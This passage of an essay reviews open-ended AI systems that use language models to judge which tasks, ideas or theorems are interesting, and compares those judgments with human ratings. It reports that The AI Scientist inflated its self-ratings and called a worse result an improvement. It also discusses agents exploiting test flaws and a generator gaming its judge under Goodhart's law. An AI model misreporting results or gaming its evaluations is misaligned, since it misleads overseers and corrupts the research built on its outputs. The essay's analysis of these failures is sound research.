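The developers also extended ANNECS, the count of new problems solved that Wang and colleagues introduced with Enhanced POET. In the new version, ANNECS-OMNI, a task counts only if a language model also judges it interesting compared with those already solved. The count kept rising for as long as the developers could afford to run the system. But for the full system, the old and new counts were identical, because every task it learned passed the extra test. This is unsurprising, since each task had passed a similar check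 before training. The extra test would be more informative if the judge were a person or a model with no part in the search.

In the paper's human evaluation, fifty people watched videos of robots attempting tasks and judged whether the robots had succeeded, but nobody asked them whether the tasks were interesting. Their judgments agreed with the automatic success test 72.7% of the time. If more than a quarter of the test's results are doubtful, some of the archive's "solved" tasks may be poor stepping stones.

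The developers can't rule out that some tasks resemble ones in the models' training data, although they searched online and didn't find the same environments. They suggest that a growing archive might lead a model well beyond what people have written about, but leave this for later research.

### Self-ratings in The AI Scientist

A similar method can select research ideas. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. It starts with a small working program from a person and builds an archive of ideas, each a variation on earlier ones. The language model that proposes an idea also rates it from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches the scientific literature and removes ideas that are too close to existing work.

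One idea was to improve an image-generating method by processing broad structure and fine detail separately. The system gave the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both novelty and feasibility. Its automated reviewer then gave the finished paper 5 out of 10 overall and recommended rejection. The scores don't strictly contradict each other, since a good idea can lead to a weak paper, but Lu and colleagues say that the model tends to overestimate its ideas. The paper also called a result an improvement when it had got 3.3% worse.

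The novelty check may also be too easy to pass. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the underlying model, 49 of 51 ideas on this topic passed, compared with 31 of 51 for Llama 3.1. Each model judged its own ideas, so the difference could reflect either better ideas or more lenient judging.

In principle, reviews of finished papers go back into the archive and influence the next ideas. But in the reported runs, Lu and colleagues saved time by generating all the ideas before any reviews came in, and they saw no drop in the average review score. The experiments therefore tested the parts of an open-ended process but not the feedback that would keep it going.

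*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), a later version, no longer needs the starting program. It prompts a model for proposals that begin with a simple, elegant question and could lead to publishable papers, then asks the model to consider their quality, novelty and feasibility. The aim has shifted from finding what is interesting to finding what a conference would accept, which is easier to test but narrower.

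This version explores a branching tree of experiments. GPT-4o picks which working experiment to extend, based on its measured performance, how the training went and the quality of the graphs (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*). At the end of each stage, a model keeps the most promising branch and drops the rest. These choices have a firmer basis than the initial ratings because they rest on experimental results as well as the model's judgment.

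The system's best-known success still involved human selection. Yamada and colleagues chose the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three papers to a conference workshop that accepts about 70% of submissions. One scored high enough to be accepted. They chose the papers for fit with the workshop's topic, correct code and proper formatting, and did not edit them. The result shows that the system can produce an acceptable paper, but not how often it would select one without human help. Yamada and colleagues list naive and underdeveloped ideas among its common failures.

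Jeff Clune, who worked on OMNI and The AI Scientist, hopes for communities of AI agents whose discoveries build on one another without end (UBC Computer Science, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026). Inflated ratings could do more damage in such a community than in a single paper, because later agents would build on the overrated ideas.

### Newer research systems

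*EvoScientist* (2026) describes another system for automated research and tests its ideas against those of rival systems. A language model compares the ideas for novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity, and human experts also compare them. On average across four rival systems, the experts preferred EvoScientist's ideas for novelty 82.5% of the time and for feasibility 64.2% of the time. The four criteria don't include interest, and an idea can meet all of them without being worth a scientist's time.

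*Discovery Foundation Models* relies more on evidence. Its system, Zetema, has to verify important steps before taking them, and connects its reasoning to results from computation or physical experiments. It can backtrack and try another branch, and it turns lessons that have held up across tasks into reusable skills. Verification prevents a search from building on false results, but it doesn't determine which true results deserve more work.

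### ASAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Some related systems use foundation models, but not to judge what is interesting. ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life), a 2024 system from Sakana AI and several collaborators, searches for simulated worlds of the kind that artificial life researchers used to design by hand. A vision-language model trained on captioned images converts each image of a simulation into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers.

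ASAL can use these numbers in three ways. It can search for a simulation whose images match a written description, for one that keeps producing images unlike its earlier ones, or for a set of simulations that differ from one another as much as possible.

The last two are forms of novelty search with a behaviour measure taken from human material. A change that would alter an image's caption is likely to register as a larger difference than a rearrangement of static, so the measure filters out some of the trivial differences that troubled earlier methods. But ASAL can miss differences that the captions rarely described, possibly including forms of artificial life unlike anything people have photographed.

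The Darwin Gödel Machine, Sakana AI's archive of agents that rewrite their own code, selects mostly by test scores. An agent proposes a change to its own program, and the system tests the new version on programming problems. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be chosen as parents.

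The archive keeps potential stepping stones that a search for the top score would discard. People chose the programming tests that determine the scores, so no model has to decide whether a change is interesting. Agents can still exploit flaws in those tests, so Goodhart's law applies here too. The method also works only where someone can supply a good test.

### How a generator could game the judge

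Zhang and colleagues expect their own method to have the same problem. They write that, by Goodhart's law, any model will show flaws once a system optimises against it. If developers trained a task generator to produce tasks that the model of interestingness labels interesting, the label might eventually stop being a good sign that a task is interesting.

Suppose a generator writes 100 tasks, half of them boring. The judge approves all 50 interesting tasks and rejects 48 of the boring ones, but wrongly approves two that include a pointless moving platform. It works well as a filter, since 50 of the 52 approved tasks are interesting. Now the developers train the generator to write tasks the judge approves. If boring tasks with moving platforms are easier to write than interesting ones, the generator may learn to write little else. Nearly everything the judge approves would then be boring,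 even though its accuracy on the original 100 tasks hasn't changed.

The good results from OMNI and OMNI-EPIC don't show how reliable the judge would be if a generator learned from its verdicts. In Crafter and BabyAI, the model sorted a fixed list of tasks. In the kitchen environment and in OMNI-EPIC, models wrote new tasks, but nobody trained them to win the judge's approval. The mathematics experiment by Bailey and colleagues came closer to testing this, and people had to intervene to rewrite the judge's instructions.

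### Adding human feedback

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose to keep correcting the language model that judges what is interesting. They call this open-endedness with human feedback, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare examples of behaviour and a model learns to predict their preferences. Researchers have used that method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

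Their version would start with a language model that already has a lot of information about human interests. People would correct its verdicts, and developers would retrain it on the corrections as often as necessary. This could remove errors such as the moving platforms and adapt the model to a specialised field or to skills it has little information about.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the proposal in the 2023 paper. Its clear advantage over Picbreeder is that people would judge only a sample of the tasks and the model would judge the rest. But the sample has to include the tasks that the model wrongly rates as interesting. Checking the highest-scoring tasks seems a sensible start, since a generator that learns to exploit the model will produce tasks that score highly. The corrections would also have to keep up with the generator, so a faster search might need more human attention.

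They suggest that human feedback could also help keep an open-ended system from choosing dangerous tasks. They also mention AI feedback, which would take less human time. But a second model trained on similar data might share the first one's blind spots and approve the same bad tasks.

Regular feedback would also provide evidence, which is mostly lacking now, about whether the idea of what is interesting that these systems use matches what people select. Gangloff points out that the systems take this idea from a foundation model without making that comparison.

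## How closely models match human judgments of interest

Zhang and colleagues wrote their own labels and compared OMNI's language models with them. Other researchers have compared models with larger groups of people, or with choices mathematicians make in their work.

A model could match people in at least four ways:

- **Average verdicts:** it gives high ratings to whatever people, on average, rate highly.
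- **Spread:** its ratings vary as much as people's do, and on the same things.
- **Reasons:** it finds things interesting for the same reasons that people do.
- **Unfamiliar material:** it still judges well when the material is new or unlike anything people have discussed.

If half of a group rates a puzzle 20 out of 100 for interest and the other half rates it 80, a model that always answers 50 matches the average exactly but is 30 points away from every individual rating. Open-ended search depends most on good judgment of unfamiliar material, because its purpose is to produce things that don't exist yet.

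### Average ratings of competition problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate problems from American school competitions. Each person rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each for at least a minute. The 18 problems were eight from the competitions, a rewritten version of each, and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" Twelve language models rated the same problems, 20 times each.

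They measured agreement by R², the share of the variation in people's average ratings that a model's average ratings can account for. It ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. For comparison, they repeatedly split the people into two random halves, whose averages agreed with an R² of 0.72. The best models therefore predicted the group's averages about as well as another small group of people would. (A model can score above 0.72 because the average of the whole group is less noisy than the average of half of it.)

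The Mistral models agreed best with people's judgments of what is interesting, even though the test included GPT-5, which is much better at mathematics. Being better at solving problems doesn't seem to bring a model's judgments closer to people's.

However, the test has only 18 problems, so its estimate of human agreement is imprecise (95% interval 0.53 to 0.87). One of the problems is a sum that nearly everyone finds dull, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

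### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff used decisions that mathematicians had already made rather than surveys. The decisions come from Mathlib, the main library of theorems for the proof-checking language Lean. Contributors have marked 3,205 of its roughly 237,000 hand-written theorems as the main results of their files and called 1,684 by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. Others appear on curated lists of famous or standard theorems. Gangloff tests whether a model can tell these theorems from the rest.

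The measure is AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a theorem that people singled out higher than one they didn't. Suppose a judge rates two main results 8 and 4, and three ordinary lemmas 6, 3 and 2. The judge ranks the main result higher in five of the six possible pairs of a main result and a lemma, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. It received each statement without the theorem's name and rated how significant mathematicians would consider it. Gangloff also measured features of each theorem, such as the length of its proof, and used the mathematicians' choices to fit a weight for each feature. Gangloff then tested the weights on files not used in the fitting.

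| Method | Marked as a main result | On a curated list | Known by a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results it rests on | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available once someone has proved it | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, from the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
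| Those features and the language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The language model did well for a judge with no training on these choices, but a set of simple measurements did slightly better. Some of those measurements came from the proofs, which the model hadn't received. When Gangloff gave the model the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it roughly tied with the measurements on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. This is probably because the model has learned which theorems people teach and survey. That knowledge helps it judge well-known theorems, but not new ones that people don't yet teach or survey.

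### Scientists' ratings of research ideas

Agreement is weaker when experts judge ideas for their own research. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had GPT-4 write personal research proposals for 110 group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society. Each proposal described a collaboration with an unnamed colleague. The leaders gave 4,451 ratings, which averaged 2.40 out of 5. The most common rating was 1, and about a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5.

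Gu and Krenn then tested whether models could predict those high ratings. They gave GPT-4o pairs of ideas, along with details of the leader's recent work, and asked which idea in each pair the leader would find more interesting. The resulting ranking had an AUROC of 0.674, compared with 0.604 for the older GPT-3.5. A small neural network trained on the leaders' ratings reached 0.632 without using the text of the ideas.

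The five ideas GPT-4o ranked highest earned a 4 or 5 about 46% of the time, nearly twice the rate for ideas picked at random. That ranking would save a scientist some reading, but more than half of the recommended ideas would still rate below a 4. Only one leader rated each idea, so it is hard to say how much better a judge could do, and a second expert might have predicted the ratings no better than GPT-4o did.

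The same study gives a reason not to use expected citations as a substitute for interest. Ideas built on pairs of concepts that a program predicted would attract many citations scored lower on average (2.35) than ideas built on random pairs (2.45), though the difference was only marginally significant.

### Where people disagree

Mishra and colleagues also compared the whole range of ratings for each problem using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the ratings in one set have to move to match the other. For the puzzle that divides a group between 20 and 80, the model that always answers 50 is at a distance of 30 from the group's ratings.

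Two random halves of the human group were 9.5 apart. The closest model, Mistral 7B, was at 12.4, and the others ranged from 15.6 to 21.9, with GPT-5 at 21.2. Several models that predicted the averages quite well therefore missed much of the disagreement among people.

Even Mistral 7B's result may reflect random variation more than taste. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and Mistral 7B's distance rose from 12.4 at a high temperature to 19.0 at a lower one. Someone who dislikes geometry will probably rate many geometry problems low, a pattern that random variation lacks, but comparing the ratings one problem at a time doesn't reveal this difference.

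Combining models helped. Mishra and colleagues tried every combination of the twelve, and a pool of three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 came within 9.1 of the human ratings. The result held when they chose the pool using some problems and tested it on others. But a pool of GPT-5 and o3 was still 20.6 away from the human ratings, so adding models doesn't help if they all give similar answers.

In mathematics, there may be less disagreement to capture. Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights to the main results, the curated lists and the named theorems together, then checked how much predictive power was lost by using it in place of a separate set for each. For main results, the shared weights had an AUROC of 0.758 and the separate ones 0.783. Measured from the 0.5 that guessing would give, the shared weights kept

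(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 91%

of the signal. The figures for lists and names were 99% and 98%. Giving algebra, probability and other subfields their own weights didn't improve the predictions either. Part of this shared taste also carried over to libraries that other communities had built for two other proof checkers.

Individual mathematicians' tastes depart from the norm in small but stable ways. Gangloff divided each of 500 prolific authors' papers into two halves and estimated from each half how that author's choices differed from the norm. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field.

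The 91 to 99% figure applies only to the features in the study, which compare each theorem with others in its own subfield. A mathematician who loves geometry and finds number theory tedious could still agree with everyone else about which number theory theorems matter most. The result provides little evidence about which subjects are worth exploring, which an open-ended system also has to decide.

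In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness outside mathematics. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a motto. Models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when people disagreed about an answer, or when the answers were about equally good. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the average ratings of equally good answers differ mostly by chance. But a system whose judge gives such answers very different scores would still keep one and discard others that people like just as much.

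### Sameness across models

Jiang and colleagues doubt that combining models would add much variety. They had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, then measured how similar the answers were using a program that turns text into numbers. Answers to the same request from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, where identical texts score 1. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

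Some of that similarity comes from answering the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed many of the original answers and found that even pairs with clearly different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8, the level that the original study treated as high. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity.

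Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. About 90% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request made the answers more varied by several measures, though it didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

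Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared research ideas from people and models in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They started from 11,683 published papers and identified a few earlier studies that probably inspired each one. They then gave the titles and abstracts of those studies to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each for a new idea. Depending on the model, 47 to 64% of the ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas.

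The instructions to look for gaps across the papers provided may have encouraged this. The human ideas also came from thousands of authors, who would be expected to vary more than a single model does. Still, all nine models leaned the same way, so pooling their ideas would not correct the imbalance. These experiments measure what models write, not how they judge, but a model that leaned the same way when judging would probably approve too many ideas of this kind.

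### Reasons, and the link with difficulty

To compare people's and models' reasons for finding a problem interesting, Mishra and colleagues asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad to rate the importance of 11 criteria, such as a simple and elegant statement. The competitors' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers for each criterion when asked the same questions 50 times. Two of the Mistral models came close to the human pattern.

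This is partly another test of spread, because a model that always gives the same answer might be giving the most common human answer. The difficulty ratings are more revealing. Among the 63 people who rated the school problems, the R² between a person's interest and difficulty ratings averaged 0.47. For the models designed to reason at length, it was at least 0.9, and for o3 it was 0.96. Noise may explain part of the gap, since each person rated a problem only once while each model rated it 20 times.

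If a model's judgments of interest correlate highly with difficulty, the model adds little to a system that already selects tasks by difficulty, because the two criteria would favour nearly the same tasks. The correlation doesn't prove that the model finds problems interesting *because* they are hard. A judge that confuses difficulty with interest might have approved the convoluted problems in Bailey and colleagues' experiment. The Olympiad competitors often gave almost the opposite reason for liking a problem, saying that its solution needed no sophisticated techniques.

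A model can predict which theorems mathematicians single out without relying on the same reasons, which the choices alone don't reveal. The features Gangloff measured favour theorems with long proofs and short statements, but a routine calculation can have a long proof, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

### Papers newer than the judge

A model might recognise an important theorem because its training data included the paper or later discussion of it. Gangloff tested for this with research papers, in which authors usually state their main results in the introduction. In 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018, the model ranked those results above the others in the same paper with an AUROC of 0.669. This is lower than in Mathlib, but the task is harder because a paper's other results include theorems the authors also thought worth stating.

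The next test used 1,418 papers that appeared between November 2025 and August 2026, after the judge's release. The judge's AUROC was 0.702 on these papers, compared with 0.674 on older papers from the same fields. Gangloff attributes the higher score to more complete source files for the newer papers. The judge did not need to have been trained on a paper to find its main results.

This is encouraging, but the new papers belong to established fields and follow familiar conventions. Their authors also chose what to include, so the judge was never tested on the much larger number of true statements that no mathematician would think worth writing down.

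### Definitions and near-copies

The judge did much worse on definitions. Mathlib's contributors have marked 2,735 definitions as important, and Gangloff found that the model picked them out with an AUROC of 0.549, barely better than guessing. Predictions based on features of the definition itself reached 0.609, and those based on its use in later work reached 0.677, although later use had added nothing for theorems.

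That fits the role of definitions in mathematics, which prove nothing by themselves but are valued for the theorems they make possible. Definitions are therefore a good example of stepping stones, and the judge was worst at recognising them. The features couldn't predict which definitions would become useful either. Gangloff suggests that an automated explorer should keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by what it can do with them.

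The judge also had difficulty picking out interesting theorems from near-copies. For 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, a language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, and a program kept those it could prove. With trivial rewordings left out, the judge ranked the original above all its variants in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for random choice.

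The fitted features seemed to do better, at 62%, but they included how predictable a statement was from the preceding text in its file, and the contributors had written that text to lead up to the original theorem. Without this clue, the features couldn't reliably reject a kind of variant missing from their training data. This is a serious limitation for open-ended search, where a generator can produce many variants of each good result.

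The two judges in these tests, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, were open models from 2024. Current models may do better, especially on near-copies, where it helps to work out what each version can prove. Judgments of definitions may be harder to improve, because much of the information that determines a definition's value doesn't exist when someone first writes it down.

### Problems written by models

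In an open-ended system, the judge mostly assesses things that a model has made. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 competition problems, removed the invalid ones by hand, and showed a selection to 30 new participants. The participants found them fairly interesting, with average ratings of 59 to 63 out of 100, and the ratings did not differ significantly between models. One of the favourites was to count the four-digit numbers that are "balanced", meaning that the digits in odd positions have the same sum as the digits in even positions.

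Models were poor at predicting which of these problems people would like. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.336 with the human ratings (R² = 0.11), which could be due to chance. Models that had agreed well with people on human-written problems showed no sign of doing better on these.

The model-written problems do seem to differ in kind from the human-written ones, since the two formed separate clusters when the researchers mapped them by meaning. The test was also harder because every problem was meant to be interesting, so none offered an easy contrast the way "28 + 13" would. But a judge in an open-ended system faces the same difficulty, because a capable generator seldom proposes anything so obviously dull.

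### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

A model that matched people perfectly would also copy their mistakes. Si, Hashimoto and Yang measured how well experts can judge a research idea before anyone has tried it in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 recruited researchers an idea about language models, without revealing where it came from. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers, which other experts then reviewed.

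| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards, reviewers rated the human ideas higher on all four, though with so few ideas this difference could be chance. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Early scores only weakly predicted later ones, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting once someone had tried them.

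These results don't show that the reviewers were wrong to be interested, because an idea can be worth exploring even if it fails. Gu and Krenn similarly treat interest as an early sign that an idea deserves more thought, before anyone considers whether it is practical. But if a system builds each new idea on the ones it rated highly, it needs a way to revise those ratings. In AI research it can do this by running experiments, and in mathematics by seeing which theorems follow from a definition.

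### Searching by an average taste

The models agree with average human judgments well enough to filter out much of what nearly everyone finds boring, which was most of what the judge had to do in OMNI's Crafter experiment. This agreement is a weaker basis for choosing among the candidates that remain.

Average ratings can also obscure ideas that a few people would pursue. Suppose ten people rate two ideas from 1 to 5. All ten give the first idea a 3, while two give the second a 5 and eight give it a 1. The averages are 3 and 1.8, so a judge that matches the average ratings perfectly would keep the first idea. On Picbreeder, the two people who liked the second idea could still have developed it, but a system with one model as its judge follows only that model's taste.

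In all of these comparisons, models rated a fixed set of items, so their ratings did not affect which items came next. In an open-ended search, each rating influences the next candidates, so a small bias can build up. A model that slightly prefers harder problems, for example, might have little effect in one round but fill the archive with convoluted problems after a thousand. Researchers could test this by starting two searches from the same archive, with people choosing in one and a model in the other, and then asking a separate group of people which resulting archive they would rather explore.

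## Whether endless discovery needs a human standard

Comparing a model's judgments with people's makes sense only if an open-ended search needs human judgment. Someone who thinks it does could mean any of three things:

1. No process can keep making discoveries without a human sense of what is interesting.
2. A process might manage without one, but only at a cost nobody can afford.
3. A process might manage cheaply, but people wouldn't value what it found.

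One counterexample is enough to refute the first claim. The second depends on how good other criteria can get, and the third on what people want from the search.

### Evolution, which had no judge

The argument for the first claim is roughly that a search has to select, because nearly everything it could produce is dull. To select well, it has to tell interesting artifacts from dull ones, which, according to the argument, only people or machines that imitate them can do.

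Discovery does require selection, as the pictures that look like static show. But life produced eyes, wings and photosynthesis over several billion years without anyone judging which organisms were interesting. Survival may happen to favour interesting organisms, in which case a process without people can do the sorting. Or interesting organisms may be a by-product of selecting for something else, in which case nothing needs to tell interesting from dull. Either way, the need for selection doesn't show that endless discovery needs a human standard.

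Human curiosity is a product of evolution, so everything that evolved up to and including the first curious people did so without it. Nobody can observe that a process is endless, only that it hasn't stopped yet. But evolution has continued for four billion years with no sign of stopping, so anyone who claims it would eventually have stopped producing new forms if people had never appeared would need to give a reason.

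A more common reply is that evolution looks inventive to us because we are its products. Our senses and needs developed among living things, so we find living things absorbing. A mind that developed inside some other process might find a rainforest as dull as we find static.

That may be true of our feelings about nature, but the first claim is about what a process needs to keep going. Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, a process needs an observer to count as open-ended, but the observer can arrive late and have no effect on the process. We can also describe much of what evolution did without mentioning our feelings. A tern can fly from one polar region to the other, and a leaf can use sunlight to make sugar. An observer who didn't care about birds or leaves could still notice that nothing on the early Earth could do either.

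A subtler version of the reply is that only a world where evolution went well has anyone to notice, so we would find ourselves in such a world even if unguided processes stalled almost everywhere else. One success shows that something is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often it happens or how many attempts a designer would need.

### The cost of doing without one

Evolution was also enormously wasteful. Very roughly 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar cells are alive today. If that number had been constant for four billion years and each cell had divided once a year, there would have been 4 × 10<sup>39</sup> divisions. A computer that carried out 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would take about 130 trillion years to simulate them, even if each division needed only one operation.

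Nobody knows how much of that activity mattered. Most of those divisions made near-copies of cells that were already common, and a program could skip them. The calculation therefore shows how much one unplanned process did, which may be far more than a designed one would need to do.

To defend the second claim, one must show that criteria without human judgment waste too much effort, that human judgment removes enough of the waste, and that nothing else would. There is evidence for the first two points. On the first, novelty search drove robots into empty space, and a reward for difficulty filled a mathematics experiment with convoluted problems. On the second, adding a language model's judgment helped agents learn more tasks in Crafter.

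The third point is the hardest to establish, because the failure of some alternatives doesn't rule out a better one. The obvious way to challenge it is to build a program that finds or improves its own standard of interest. Researchers have been trying to do this since the 1970s.

### AM and its programming language

AM, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering mathematical concepts, began with a human standard. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes about 250 heuristics that proposed small tasks for the program, each with reasons. For example, a task might be to generalise the concept of a prime number because primes had proved so useful. AM always worked on the task with the highest priority. Other heuristics scored the results for usefulness and interest.

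Lenat gave AM about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets. Within an hour, AM had rediscovered hundreds of familiar ideas, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the fact that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way.

This looked like the start of something much bigger, but Haase recalls in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. AM had no good heuristics for the new fields it reached and couldn't invent any.

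Lenat later concluded that the heuristics had received too much of the credit. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by editing the code. For example, a program might check whether two lists are identical by comparing them item by item. Deleting the step that compares the items leaves only a check that both lists end at the same time, so the program now tests whether they have the same number of items.

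In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat attributes AM's high rate of useful concepts to a deep relationship between Lisp and mathematics. John McCarthy built the foundations of mathematics into Lisp when he designed it, so a small change to the code of a useful concept often produced another useful concept.

This could make a selection criterion look much better than it is. To take invented numbers, suppose a criterion approves 80% of useful concepts and 20% of useless ones. If half of the candidates are useful, then 80% of the approved concepts are useful. If only one candidate in a thousand is useful, that share falls to 0.4%, even though the criterion hasn't changed.

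Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, add that this raises the question of "where the meaning really resides" in a program's discoveries. AM's test for lists of equal length tests numerical equality only if someone reads the lists as numbers. Human judgment therefore entered AM through the heuristics, the choice of language and Lenat's interpretation of the output.

### EURISKO and the search for new heuristics

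In his next program, EURISKO, Lenat tried to automate the discovery of heuristics. If this had worked easily, the program could have developed its own standards for each new field. But the edits that had worked so well in AM almost always made good heuristics useless, and often harmful.

One of EURISKO's rules splits a list of jobs into about three parts if the list is more than four times the average length. A random edit to the code for a rule like that will probably break it, because Lisp has no special relationship with heuristics that would make such edits useful.

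Lenat designed a language that spreads each heuristic over dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that changing one slot usually gives another meaningful heuristic. Lenat reports that EURISKO discovered some powerful concepts, designs and heuristics with this language. It worked on eight subjects, ranging from number theory to the design of naval fleets.

EURISKO revised part of its own standard, but only after a person had spent years designing it so that most revisions would make sense. Its persistence with a topic also came from human experience. Lenat had noticed that discoveries in a field tend to come in bursts, with lulls between them, and that a researcher who leaves at the first lull makes only superficial discoveries. The program therefore stayed with a topic for minutes or, occasionally, days. It could also rewrite the code that controlled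 its choices, but every attempt caused bugs.

### HR and its general measures

Simon Colton's program HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, used a few general rules instead of hundreds of specialised ones. Rules like these can get from multiplication to prime numbers in three steps, by finding which numbers divide which, counting each number's divisors, and keeping the numbers with exactly two.

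In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues rebuilt five of HR's measures of interest. The last column of the table applies these measures to prime numbers in an invented theory with 50 entries. In this example, the program has checked the numbers from 1 to 10 and used primes to build five other entries.

| Measure | Calculation | Score for "prime number" |
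|---|---|---|
| Novelty | share of entries with exactly the same known examples (lower is more novel) | 1/50 = 0.02 |
| Parsimony | 1 ÷ the number of values the concept relates | 1/1 = 1 |
| Productivity | share of entries that use the concept | 5/50 = 0.1 |
| Applicability | share of the cases checked that are examples | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 ÷ the number of steps needed to build it | 1/3 = 0.33 |

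None of these formulas refers to people, although Colton chose them. They also don't separate dull concepts from interesting ones very well. "One more than a multiple of 3" is a much duller concept than "prime number", but like the primes it has four examples up to 10 (1, 4, 7 and 10). It could easily get the same scores for novelty, parsimony and applicability, and it takes few steps to build. The primes could score higher on productivity, but only after the program had already chosen to build on them.

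### EvoAbstract: evolving a measure of interest

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried to have a program find a better measure of interest. They built an environment called FERMAT, in which a program develops a mathematical theory step by step. At each step, it can define a new concept with one of nine rules, make a conjecture with one of four, or try to settle a conjecture with an automatic prover. The measure of interest guides its choices.

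Their method, EvoAbstract, evolves these measures:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives some of the best measures so far and writes new ones. Each is a short Python program that gives a concept a score, based on the theory so far.
2. FERMAT uses each new measure to guide 16 separate explorations.
3. The measure's fitness is the average number of items it finds from a list that people prepared in advance.
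4. Every eight rounds, the language model looks for useful pieces of code in the best measures and puts them in a library, which it can draw on when it writes later ones.

The number theory list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. The list for finite fields, which are small number systems with their own addition and multiplication, has 67 items. The table gives the average number of items found in a run of up to 60 seconds, from three starting points. The last two rows are averages for the best measure from each of four separate attempts.

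| Measure of interest | Zero and counting | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Written by GPT-4o, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| Written by GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| Evolved without the library | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
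| Evolved with the library (EvoAbstract) | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The evolved measures clearly beat the others, especially when the search started from basic arithmetic. The library made little difference. EvoAbstract's lead from basic arithmetic was small compared with the variation between attempts, and the simpler version, without the library, did better from the other two starting points. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the library helped early on but then kept the language model to familiar patterns.

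HR's novelty measure did about as well as random choice, but this may not count against novelty itself. The formula as printed gives the highest scores to the least novel concepts, so a program that selected for high scores would have favoured repetition.

The GPT-4o rows are relevant to the second claim. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of mathematics, but the measures it wrote in a single attempt were on average only slightly better than no measure. They tended to give high scores to early concepts that led nowhere useful. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, did much better when it could improve its measures over many rounds, so the feedback must have supplied most of what was missing. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that people can recognise what is interesting more easily than they can define it. But GPT-4o had to write a formula here, and it might have done better by judging the concepts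 directly, as OMNI's models do.

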